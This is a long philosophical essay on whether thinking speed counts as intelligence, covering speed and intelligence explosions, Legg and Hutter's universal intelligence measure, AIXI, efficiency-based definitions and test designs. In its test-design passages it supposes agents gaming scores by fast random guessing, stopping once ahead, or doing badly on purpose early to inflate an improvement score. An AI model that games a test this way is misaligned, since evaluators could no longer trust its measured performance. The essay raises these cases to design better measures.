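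Hutter also hesitates because many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which can stop at any moment and give the best answer they have found so far. A chess program of this type looks further ahead in the same time on a faster computer, so it plays better moves. The faster and slower computers therefore have different policies. Hutter notes that more time doesn't always help, because on realistic learning problems many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. He concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence".

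That is a fair conclusion, but his two difficulties have different sources. When two programs behave identically, the extra speed only produces the same answers sooner, and the remaining dispute is about whether their inner workings matter. When an anytime algorithm plays better chess, the extra speed has let it do more thinking per answer. Because deadlines are so common, nearly any speed-up can have that effect, so a distinction that is sharp in theory may be hard to apply to a particular machine.

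Hutter also wonders whether AI has progressed mainly through better hardware or better software. If hardware drove most of the progress, speed has nothing to do with intelligence, and humans are truly intelligent, then human-level machine intelligence might still have been a long way off when he was writing. This argument is weakened by the fact that better hardware provides more than speed. It also lets people build and train larger models, which may give answers that a smaller model would never reach at any speed.

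### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

A mind that designs computers could use its speed to make itself faster. Hutter traces this idea to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems with human ability then take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one year by an outside clock. Later doublings take six months, three months and so on.

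The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds four. Twenty doublings make a mind about a million times faster, and on this schedule the twentieth comes about two minutes before the end of the fourth year. By then the researchers would have done only 40 subjective years of work. They would not have needed to become cleverer, as long as each doubling stayed as easy as the one before.

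The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes such a speed explosion from Good's intelligence explosion. He uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion "whether or not" a speed explosion accompanies it. Either could happen alone. Yudkowsky's researchers might become a million times faster without having any idea that the original researchers could not have had. Or each generation of machines might design a better mind that ran at ordinary speed. Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis, but complains that he avoids defining intelligence and argues instead that various abilities correlated with it might explode, which tells us little about what a society of vastly intelligent beings would be like.

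The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a similar confusion in recent mathematical models of AI systems that improve AI. Many of them use an equation of the form

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

where A measures the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord does not expect any real quantity to do that, but he thinks the equation could fit reality well for part of the way.

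Yudkowsky's schedule roughly follows an equation of this kind, with speed as A and r equal to 2. In each subjective year, the researchers' speed grows in proportion to its current value. The researchers also go through subjective years at a rate proportional to their speed, so in calendar time their speed grows roughly in proportion to its square.

Economists have a more cautious version, in which progress depends on the amount of research labor, L:

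dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The constant λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The constant β is greater than zero, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, these penalties rule out even exponential growth. But Davidson and colleagues, whose 2026 model Ord discusses, suppose that AI can already do research as well as a person, and let A stand for how efficiently it uses its chips. The amount of labor is then the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

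dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

and if λ is larger than β, the exponent is greater than 1 and growth is explosive again. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 give an exponent of 1.2.

Ord points out that efficiency, or more precisely labor, explodes in this model. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. They might run twice as many AI researchers or, where the hardware allows, the same number twice as fast, but each researcher is as able as before. A millionfold rise in A could therefore give us a million copies of a mind or one mind running a million times faster, but not a better mind at ordinary speed. Ord notes that Solomonoff, and later the roboticist Hans Moravec, took the same approach in their own equations.

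Ord also considers the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a definite date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks toward zero. Yudkowsky's schedule meets this condition because the generation time halves at every step. If no generation could take less than a month, perhaps because a factory had to make the new chips, speed would double once a month from the sixth doubling onward and never become infinite. The millionfold speed-up would still arrive, but in just over five years instead of four.

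Models of exploding labor may understate what could happen, because the AI researchers could also spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent. Ord therefore treats such models as "something of a lower bound" and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

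## Which definitions of intelligence ignore speed?

Before Hutter complained that Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence, he had developed his own definition with Shane Legg. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition does not mention time, and neither do several of those they collected, such as Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems".

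Psychologists had begun to look beyond speed by 1905, when Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test. Francis Galton's earlier tests had timed people's reactions, among other things, but Binet preferred more complex tasks such as counting coins and defining words. Legg and Hutter later expressed their definition as an equation, which makes it possible to work out how much a speed-up affects intelligence as they define it.

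### The equation

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. In their first example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads there will be before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after enough tosses and change the guess.

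An agent with policy π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon and μ stands for an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment if it follows its policy forever. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. That includes coin games, chess and, as far as anyone knows, worlds with the same physics as ours.

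K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because its shortest description is usually the list of digits itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20.

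Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it "only a theoretical definition", unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. But we can sometimes tell which of two agents would score higher. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple program that learns which actions have worked well would score higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Making Deep Blue a million times faster would improve its chess but hardly change its score, since chess is one environment among infinitely many.

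### Why speed drops out

The score depends only on the agent's policy, which specifies only which action follows each history. A history is an ordered list of observations, rewards and actions, with no times attached. Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent arrives at its action, and even allow the agent to be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Their formal version of the coin game omits the deadline, and the player sees the result only after guessing, however long that takes.

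If a mind becomes a million times faster but only gives the same answers sooner, its policy stays the same, so it collects the same reward in every environment and its Υ does not change. By this measure, Dennett's fast and slow machines are equally intelligent. The definition is speed-blind, meaning it gives two agents the same score whenever they act alike, however long each takes.

The agent must also wait however long the environment takes to respond. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that some environments would take so long to produce each observation that even a short test could last far too long. This is a serious problem for running the test, but it doesn't affect the score.

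### When more thinking raises the score

A speed-up can still raise Υ if the agent uses the extra speed to think more before each answer. Another of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, for a small reward, or climb, for none. An agent at the top slides down on its next turn and gets a much larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever, while one that considers the next two will keep climbing and collect more than five times as much in the long run.

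Suppose an ordinary mind always acts within a second but would need a minute to look two turns ahead, so it rests. If the same mind ran a million times faster, it would have time to look ahead and would climb instead. Its policy would change, and its score would go up.

But the ordinary mind could have got the same score by thinking for a minute before it acted. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so a slower copy of a fast mind can follow any policy the fast mind can by taking longer over each action. An hour of thinking at a million times human speed earns no higher score than 114 years of thinking at ordinary speed, and agents in this framework have no limit on their lifespan. Υ can rise with the amount of thinking an agent does, but it doesn't depend on how fast the agent thinks.

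The rise in Υ might also be small. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the simplest 16 or so environments could have about 95% of the total weight. If an ordinary mind already did as well as possible in those, extra thinking could add at most the remaining 5%. The same limit would apply to a better mind, so a small rise doesn't have to mean a small difference in ability.

The four cases then come out as follows.

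| Case | Same thinking per answer | More thinking per answer |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mind | The starting score | May rise, if the mind waits longer before it acts |
| The same mind a million times faster | No change | May rise, but no further than a patient ordinary mind could go |
| A million copies of it | No change if every copy gives the same answer | May rise if the copies divide the work and pool their results |
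| A better mind at ordinary speed | Higher | May be higher still |

To get a score as a group, the million copies would have to act as a single agent that sends one action per turn. Pooling their work could improve that action, but a single copy with enough time and paper could do all the work itself, one piece after another, and choose the same action. Assuming that "better" means collecting more reward across the whole range of environments, only the better mind is sure to score higher, and it would do so even if it ran a million times slower than an ordinary mind.

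### Putting a clock in the environment

Legg and Hutter say that taking turns "is not a serious restriction", and their framework can describe an environment that keeps changing while the agent decides. For example, traffic on a road could move every hundredth of a second, and if the agent hasn't chosen an action in time, its action for that turn would count as "do nothing". Dennett's fast machine needs half a second to start dodging a car, so it does nothing for 50 turns, while the slow one does nothing for 50 million. Described this way, the two machines have different policies, and the slow one scores much worse on the road.

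The equation is the same as before, but the way a physical machine is translated into a policy has changed. One translation uses the answer the machine would eventually give, and the other uses whatever it has produced by each tick of a clock. The second makes the score depend on the length of a tick. If the clock ticked once a year, both of Dennett's machines would dodge in time, but if it ticked a billion times a second, any human would miss millions of turns while catching a ball.

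Legg and Hutter evidently intend the first translation, because they allow a policy to be a function that no computer could calculate. A machine that had to answer by the next tick could not follow such a policy.

### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Some definitions include a limit on resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider adding such a limit "to be either superfluous, or wrong".

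If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition does not need to mention them, because every real agent already has to live with them. This argument holds for memory. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that cannot remember its last action will never learn to alternate, so its score will suffer. The argument fails for time, at least when the environment waits for the agent to act, because slowness then does not lower the score. Someone who thinks speed matters would therefore have to mention it in the definition.

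Adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence would be wrong if those limits turned out not to be fundamental. Legg and Hutter say that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because their resources were no longer scarce. They make a similar complaint about a test that uses only problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly. They suggest that if a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems, those machines would be more intelligent.

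That is a good objection to any definition that requires resources to be scarce. It is much weaker against an efficiency definition, which scores achievement relative to a resource used, such as time. A definition based on achievement per second would still give extremely powerful machines extremely high scores.

Legg and Hutter also argue against efficiency definitions, on the grounds that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. A rat's brain weighs about two grams and a human brain about 1,300, so a definition based on ability per gram would rate that rat hundreds of times more intelligent than us, which seems absurd.

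But the rat in this example differs from us in brain size, and its thinking speed is unspecified. Suppose two rats with human abilities can both work out how to open a complicated lock, but one needs a minute and the other needs 20 years. Calling these two equally intelligent is much less natural, because a long enough delay, unlike a small brain, can reduce what a rat achieves. Rats usually live for two or three years, so the slower one would never open the lock.

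Legg and Hutter could reply that the slow rat, like the swimmer in the desert, has the ability and lacks only the chance to use it. This view is coherent, but it assumes that intelligence consists in what an agent would do if it had the time, and the original rat example doesn't support that assumption.

People also treat quickness as a sign of intelligence. If one student solves a problem in a minute and the rest of the class need an hour, most teachers will think that student is the cleverest. One reason is that they expect the student to solve harder problems in the hour, including some that the others would never solve. If the others could solve all of those problems too, only more slowly, there would be less reason to call them less intelligent. Some people still would, and the rat example doesn't refute them. It shows that brain size is irrelevant, and probably that energy use is too,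 but not whether time is.

Legg and Hutter count time only in their proposal for a workable test, which replaces K with a measure called Levin's Kt. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With logarithms to base 2, an environment that takes a million times as many steps to simulate gets a millionth of the weight. They suggest the change mainly because Kt can be computed and K cannot. They also find it intuitive, because we would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

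If a longer running time can make an environment less simple, a longer thinking time could arguably make an agent less intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that Kt measures running time in steps of computation, because an object's complexity cannot depend on the speed of the machine that runs it. A measure of intelligence built the same way would favor agents that need fewer steps, but it would give an ordinary mind and its million-times-faster copy the same score.

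### The agent that never moves

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. Hutter described it before he and Legg wrote their definition. AIXI begins with every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight, just as Υ does. Before each action, it works out how likely each environment is, given everything it has seen so far. It then considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. A specialist might beat it in a particular environment, but no agent can have a higher total score.

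No computer could run AIXI, because it needs K, which cannot be computed. Legg and Hutter say the rest of the calculation would be practically infeasible even if K were available. A machine that tried to follow AIXI exactly would never make its first guess about the two coins. It seems strange for a theory of intelligence to give its top score to an agent that could not act. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) counts "giant amounts of computational resources" among AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, and describes Orseau and Ring's attempt to build a more realistic theory of agents that exist in space and time. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), think any practical measure must account for the agent's computation time.

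Another difficulty is that unlimited time removes Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. Suppose an ordinary mind, given ten thousand years and enough paper, would design a far better mind, work through that mind's reasoning by hand and copy down its answer. Because the environment stays paused until the agent acts, and everything between an observation and the next action counts as part of the agent, the ordinary mind would get the same score as the better mind it had designed, though few people would call them equally intelligent.

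Legg and Hutter's reply to complaints of this kind is that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". They say this in answer to Block, whose search machine looks up its replies in an enormous table. If such a machine really could succeed in a huge range of environments, they would call it highly intelligent, however absurdly it worked. (Block's own machine would probably score badly, since its table contains only hour-long conversations.)

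Legg and Hutter do think efficiency matters, but as a separate goal. They say a key aim of AI research is to find the algorithms that produce the most intelligence per unit of computing resources. Agents that learn from fewer observations, which Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient", also score higher on Υ, but taking each turn faster doesn't raise an agent's score. On this view, software that let a mind do the same thinking a million times faster on the same hardware would make it far more efficient but no more intelligent.

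Legg and Hutter defend impractical definitions by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no significant regularity, which nobody can fully check. If they instead defined it as passing a certain set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that tests of it will be imperfect. That is a reasonable defense of a definition that nobody can compute. But it justifies leaving speed out only if speed is a practical matter, like the resources needed to run a test, and people who value quick thinking would not accept that it is.

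### A report that adds a deadline

Nearly two decades later, Legg and Hutter returned to their measure as part of a Google DeepMind team. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They use Υ as a guide to describe a continuum of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well above it, and AIXI is at the far end. Their use of the score is "not literal", but it helps them think about what happens as the range of tasks widens.

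In their report, Genewein and colleagues treat speed partly as a means to intelligence. They list faster internal processing among the advantages of digital minds, and say that extra computing power can be used to run either more steps in a row or more steps at once. Some algorithms that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computation and running time, but the crudest of them need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much computation as the last, for example, a millionfold speed-up would raise intelligence by only six steps.

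But speed also appears in their working description of ASI. They ask for a system that reliably outperforms "tens of thousands of well-coordinated expert-level humans" who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It should also do the same tasks faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work over the decade, and an ASI would have to produce something better within a year.

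Taken literally, this conflicts with Υ. Two systems could give identical answers to every problem, all better than the experts' answers, but one could take a year over each and the other ten. They would have the same policy and therefore the same score, but only the first would meet the description of an ASI.

The conflict is milder than it looks, because a system must outperform the experts as well as be fast. A system that merely reached an average person's conclusions a million times sooner would not qualify. Genewein and colleagues also don't always mention speed. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes a shorter description from their report, which requires only that an ASI outperform thousands of experts who work for years.

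Even the shorter version limits how long the humans can work because, as Genewein and colleagues note, people with unlimited time and modern technology could reach the level of an ASI on any task by building one and letting it do the work. The same problem arises with the patient mind that designs a better one between turns. Υ does not avoid this problem, but setting a deadline does, and so does requiring the experts to use the technology of 2010.

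Genewein and colleagues considered a description of ASI that does not mention time. A system would be an ASI if adding a large group of humans made virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against this description because it might set the bar much higher and could give the false impression that people would no longer have a role. The rejected description would have fitted Υ better than the one they chose.

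They also suggest a change to Υ that could remove the conflict, although they don't propose it for that purpose. If the set of all computable tasks seems too broad, one could limit it to tasks of present or future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Many of the tasks people care about have deadlines, such as forecasting a storm before it arrives. If the environments included those deadlines and did not wait for the agent, a system that was too slow would lose reward and get a lower score. Once a system could meet the deadlines, more speed would help only if it used the extra time to improve its work. If a forecast is due at six in the evening, a system that finishes at noon gets no more credit than one that finishes an equally good forecast at five.

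## Which definitions count speed, and what do they count?

A definition of intelligence can include speed by setting a deadline, by dividing what a mind achieves by the resources it uses, or simply by mentioning speed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes a definition of the third kind from the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who call intelligence "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. But "rapidly" could mean in few seconds, in few steps or after few attempts. Running a mind a million times faster reduces the seconds it needs, but not necessarily the steps or attempts.

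### One exam, two divisors

Suppose an ordinary mind works through 100 hard problems, spends an hour on each and solves 60. A copy that runs a million times faster takes the same steps and solves the same 60. A better mind also spends an hour on each problem and uses the same number of operations, but solves 80. A fast guesser answers as quickly as the fast copy and gets one in 100 right. The table also includes a million copies of the ordinary mind, each running at normal speed, with enough problems to keep them all busy.

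| Contestant | Share solved | Solved per hour | Solved per hour's worth of the ordinary mind's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mind | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same mind a million times faster | 60% | 600,000 | 0.6 |
| A million copies of it | 60% | 600,000 | 0.6 |
| A better mind at ordinary speed | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A fast guesser | 1% | 10,000 | 0.01 or 10,000 |

The fast copy gets 750,000 times as much done per hour as the better mind. It gets less done per operation, though, and the same amount as the original.

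The guesser has two possible scores per operation because there are two ways to be fast. If it runs on very fast hardware and performs as many operations per problem as the others, it solves only 0.01 problems per hour's worth of operations. If it is fast because a guess takes a millionth as many operations, it solves 10,000, more than any of the others. Either way, it solves over 16,000 times as many problems per hour as the ordinary mind. It would be the best choice for opening a combination lock, where wrong guesses do no harm and the right one is easy to recognize because it opens the lock, but its answers to most other problems would not be useful.

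In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares rival definitions using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap judged definitions of a vague everyday concept by how close they were to ordinary usage and how exact, simple and fruitful for science they were. He thought it made little sense to ask whether one was right or wrong. He also concluded that people used the word "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. "Intelligence" may be ambiguous in a similar way, between how much a mind gets done (problems solved per hour) and how good its methods are (problems solved per operation).

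The plain hourly rate is exact, but so is the time someone takes to run 100 meters, which is Chen's example of a useless definition of intelligence. The hourly rate is not much closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, because it ranks the guesser above the ordinary mind.

### Hyperactive agents

Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, illustrates the difficulty with a class of students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can on an unfamiliar subject. One student gets 10 right out of 15, another gets 18 out of 42, and a slow, careful one gets 4 out of 5. A fourth answers 5,000 exercises at random and gets 50 right. The random student wins if the teacher counts correct answers, while the careful student wins if the teacher uses the proportion correct, despite having attempted only five exercises.

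The teacher might try a compromise, such as multiplying the proportion correct by the square root of the number of exercises done per hour. The student with 18 out of 42 then comes first with a score of 3.9, and the random student comes last with 1. But someone who got only one exercise in a thousand right could overtake them all by doing 16 million an hour. The square root raises the speed that a guesser needs, but as long as the score keeps rising with speed, a fast enough agent can make up for terrible accuracy.

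In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber consider it "seriously flawed" to give an agent unlimited time and then weight its performance by the resources it consumed. They object that a "hyperactive" agent, which acts extremely fast and at random, can multiply a tiny reward by an enormous number. The guesser example shows that this can also happen when resources are measured in operations instead of time.

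### How to stop a fast guesser from winning

One repair is to penalize mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use "balanced" environments, in which rewards range from −1 to 1 and random behavior earns nothing on average. Similarly, the examiner could deduct 1/99 of a mark for each wrong answer. The guesser's 99 wrong answers would then cancel out its one right answer, leaving a score of zero even when multiplied by a million. The ordinary mind would keep 59.6 of its 60 marks.

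The deductions stop an agent from gaining by pure guessing, but an agent slightly better than chance can still gain by answering quickly. A fast contestant who got two in 100 right would earn about one mark per 100 problems after deductions, or about 10,000 marks an hour. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore also divide the total reward by the number of actions, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the same performance more often. Speed then helps only if the agent learns from the extra experience it gets in the time allowed.

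An agent may also be able to inflate its average reward by choosing when to stop. Suppose each random guess earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. A fast guesser could continue until its average was above zero, then do nothing for the rest of the test. Half the time, its first guess would succeed and it would stop with an average of 1. If it failed once and then succeeded twice, it would stop with an average of 1/3. Hernández-Orallo calculates that this strategy has an expected average of nearly 0.6, even though random guessing should average zero.

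His remedy is to ignore part of the record of an agent that has stopped. If the agent has taken n actions, the last of them at time t, and the test ends at time τ, the score is its average reward over only the first

n* = ⌊n × t/τ⌋

actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that takes 100 actions in the first minute and then stops has only ten of them counted after ten minutes, and only one after 100 minutes. The guesser that retired after a single lucky guess loses it immediately, because any fraction of one rounds down to zero. An agent that acts until the end keeps its whole record.

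Hernández-Orallo proves that a random agent cannot keep a positive score in the long run by stopping. An agent can still use subtler tricks, such as pausing whenever the next reward is likely to lower its average. He accepts this, partly because good timing may help distinguish good agents from bad ones.

Another solution, from Schaul and colleagues, is to give each agent a fixed amount of time. The agent starts in a learning phase, in which rewards don't count, and chooses when to switch permanently to an evaluation phase. Its score is its average reward over the attempts it completes after switching, and an agent that never switches gets zero. They also considered scoring how much an agent improves between early and late attempts, but an agent could raise that score by doing badly on purpose at first.

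This arrangement allows very different agents to be measured on the same scale. One agent might find a good strategy by reasoning, without practice, while another might quickly try thousands of strategies and use the best one in the evaluation phase. A mind that ran a million times faster could practice a great deal, but it would get no credit for giving the same answers sooner.

A faster agent might not even get the extra practice. Schaul and colleagues would like to measure the budget in units that don't depend on the hardware, such as the number of instructions a processor carries out. A faster processor would then use up its budget sooner. They would also prefer the environment to keep changing while the agent thinks, so that slow agents lose opportunities. But if the environment's clock also advanced with the agent's instruction count, a faster processor would speed up the environment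 as much as the agent, and the score would stay the same.

### An hour on the anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe have two main reasons for wanting time to count. They think a system that quickly finds a reasonable action, and improves on it if it has longer, is more adaptable than one that produces nothing good for a long time. They also worry that ignoring computation makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because a program that searched through every possibility would qualify as intelligent. The second reason supports counting steps more than seconds, since an exhaustive search could meet any deadline on fast enough hardware.

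An examiner can stop the "anytime" test at any moment for a rough score or leave it running for a better one. The test starts with a very simple environment and gives the agent one microsecond in it. After each environment, the time limit grows by half. The environments get more complex when the agent earns positive rewards and simpler when it earns negative ones. The final score is the average reward over all the environments. Because the time limits start so low and grow so quickly, the examiner doesn't need to know in advance whether the agent thinks in microseconds or minutes.

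A person who needs one second to press a button scores zero in the first 35 environments, because each ends before they can act. A copy of that person running a million times faster can take part almost from the start. The test gets through 52 environments in an hour, so two-thirds of the person's results are automatic zeros. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but the effect fades very slowly. The test gets through 60 environments in a day and only 74 in a year, so even then nearly half the person's results would be zeros.

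Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. This version ignores speed, so the person and the fast copy get the same score if they act alike, although testing the person takes much longer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that treating speed and intelligence as independent is "quite an assumption", but they want examiners to be able to adjust how much speed matters to suit the purpose of the test.

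*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* counts speed more directly, by letting the environment change at any step of the agent's computation. An agent that thinks for longer then risks acting on out-of-date information, which is Dennett's argument about the car in mathematical form. The measure doesn't need a separate penalty for slowness, but the result depends on how many steps the agent can take for each change in the world.

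### Dividing by computation

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's definition counts the computation an agent uses instead of the time it takes. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a range of environments, with more weight on the goals and environments that matter for that kind of agent. He then divides this ability by the computational resources the agent uses and calls the result "efficient pragmatic general intelligence".

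On the exam, this is the last column of the table. A faster chip that carries out the same operations leaves the score unchanged, while better software raises it. Thinking for longer will often lower it. If the ordinary mind doubled its thinking and solved 70 problems instead of 60, its score would fall from 0.6 to 0.35 problems per hour's worth of operations. A mind can therefore score higher by stopping early, even when further thought would let it solve problems it otherwise could not, which is sensible in a measure of efficiency but odd in a measure of intelligence.

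Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, also divides by resources, but starts with a different measure of achievement. Suppose a mind brings about some outcome. Take all the outcomes that were possible and work out what fraction are at least as good, judged by that mind's own preferences. If the fraction is p, the mind has exerted

log<sub>2</sub>(1/p)

bits of "optimization power". Hitting a target that only one outcome in a thousand would hit takes about 10 bits, and one in a million takes about 20. Dividing by the resources used gives intelligence, which Yudkowsky sums up as "efficient optimization".

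Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from power because power depends partly on the resources available to a mind. One reader objected that by Yudkowsky's definition, cutting off a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make the man less powerful, but if he could still shape the world as he wished without limbs, he must be very intelligent. For the same reason, Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid even though it has produced butterflies, which engineers cannot build. It needed millions of species and billions of years.

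Shane Legg, whose own definition leaves out resources, objected in the discussion below the essay that the size of a target isn't enough to tell how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to find if the whole space slopes smoothly toward it, while a much larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no helpful structure. He concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could score very highly without being a powerful mind "in any reasonable sense".

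A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* gave an example in which the easier of two tasks takes more bits of optimization. Suppose a program has to output 10 million identical bits. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Now suppose the 10 million bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Vastly more outputs qualify, so success takes fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Dividing by the resources used favors the easy task even more, because printing 10 million zeros also takes far less computation.

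Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because the reader has already thought of the short program that solves it. If someone had to submit random strings to a machine that returned only yes or no, the first task would be harder. He distinguishes between how difficult a problem feels, the optimization power that goes into solving it, and the intelligence used.

That explains why people aren't impressed by the string of zeros, but it doesn't change the program's score. A better defense is that Yudkowsky wants to measure optimization across many domains. A program that only prints zeros would fail almost everywhere else, just as Deep Blue does on Legg and Hutter's measure. But the example shows that bits of optimization from different problems are not interchangeable, so adding them up across domains also requires judging which problems are hard.

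Yudkowsky himself calls division by resources "very naive" in the later essay. He compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspects the second is much better designed. A comparison with random search supports him. If each operation could generate and check one random possibility, a trillion operations would find something about as good as the best one in a trillion, which is 40 bits, and two trillion would reach only 41. The first mind therefore does no better than random search, which would need more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match the second.

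He concedes that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. If two minds have the same resources and one does better, it ranks higher, but some pairs of minds have no ranking. The better mind on the exam ranks above the ordinary one. The fast copy also ranks above the ordinary mind if time is a resource, since it achieves the same result in less time. But the fast copy and the better mind cannot be ranked against each other, because the better mind solved more problems and the fast copy used less time. A partial ordering is less satisfying than a number, but it doesn't require deciding how many solved problems an hour is worth.

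A definition can also take account of computation without dividing by it. In *Stochastic Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) measures a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps required to solve it. With logarithms to base 2, a task that needs a million steps has a difficulty of about 20, and one that needs two million has a difficulty of about 21. An examiner could then compare minds by how difficult a task each can solve. Printing 10 million zeros takes at least 10 million steps, so its difficulty is about 23, which is small compared with 9,999,999 bits.

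### Counting examples and moves

A mind can also be efficient with experience. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is a poor guide, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In outline, each task contributes

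skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the score. Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is what it learned from along the way, and generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test go beyond that experience.

Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game. One plays well after five games, while the other needs 500 to reach the same standard. If they began with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first a far more efficient learner. If the second player's mind ran a million times faster, they could finish their 500 games almost at once, as long as their opponents could keep up, but they would still need 500. However, they might use the extra speed to study each game for subjective months before starting the next, and so learn from 20 games what used to take 500. Their score on Chollet's measure would then rise, because they had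 replaced experience with thinking. Chollet notes that one could also count computation, time, energy or risk, but his main formula leaves them out.

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version of his benchmark, applies a similar idea to small video games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. To score each level, the benchmark divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the system took and squares the result, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

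Under this rule, the guesser loses points for every careless move, however quickly it makes it. Counting actions is therefore a good safeguard against rewarding hyperactive agents. But the rule ignores thinking time, so the fast copy can think for a subjective century before each move without losing points. A system that reasons for a second per move gets the same score as one that reasons for a year if they make the same moves.

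### The best program for the machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian take the machine's speed as given, and ask how well a program uses it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they call a program "bounded optimal" if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environments. In symbols, the best program is

ℓ* = argmax V(ℓ, M, E)

where ℓ ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V is the value each would achieve in the environments E, allowing for the time it takes to decide. Unlike AIXI, a bounded-optimal program never has to do more than its machine can manage.

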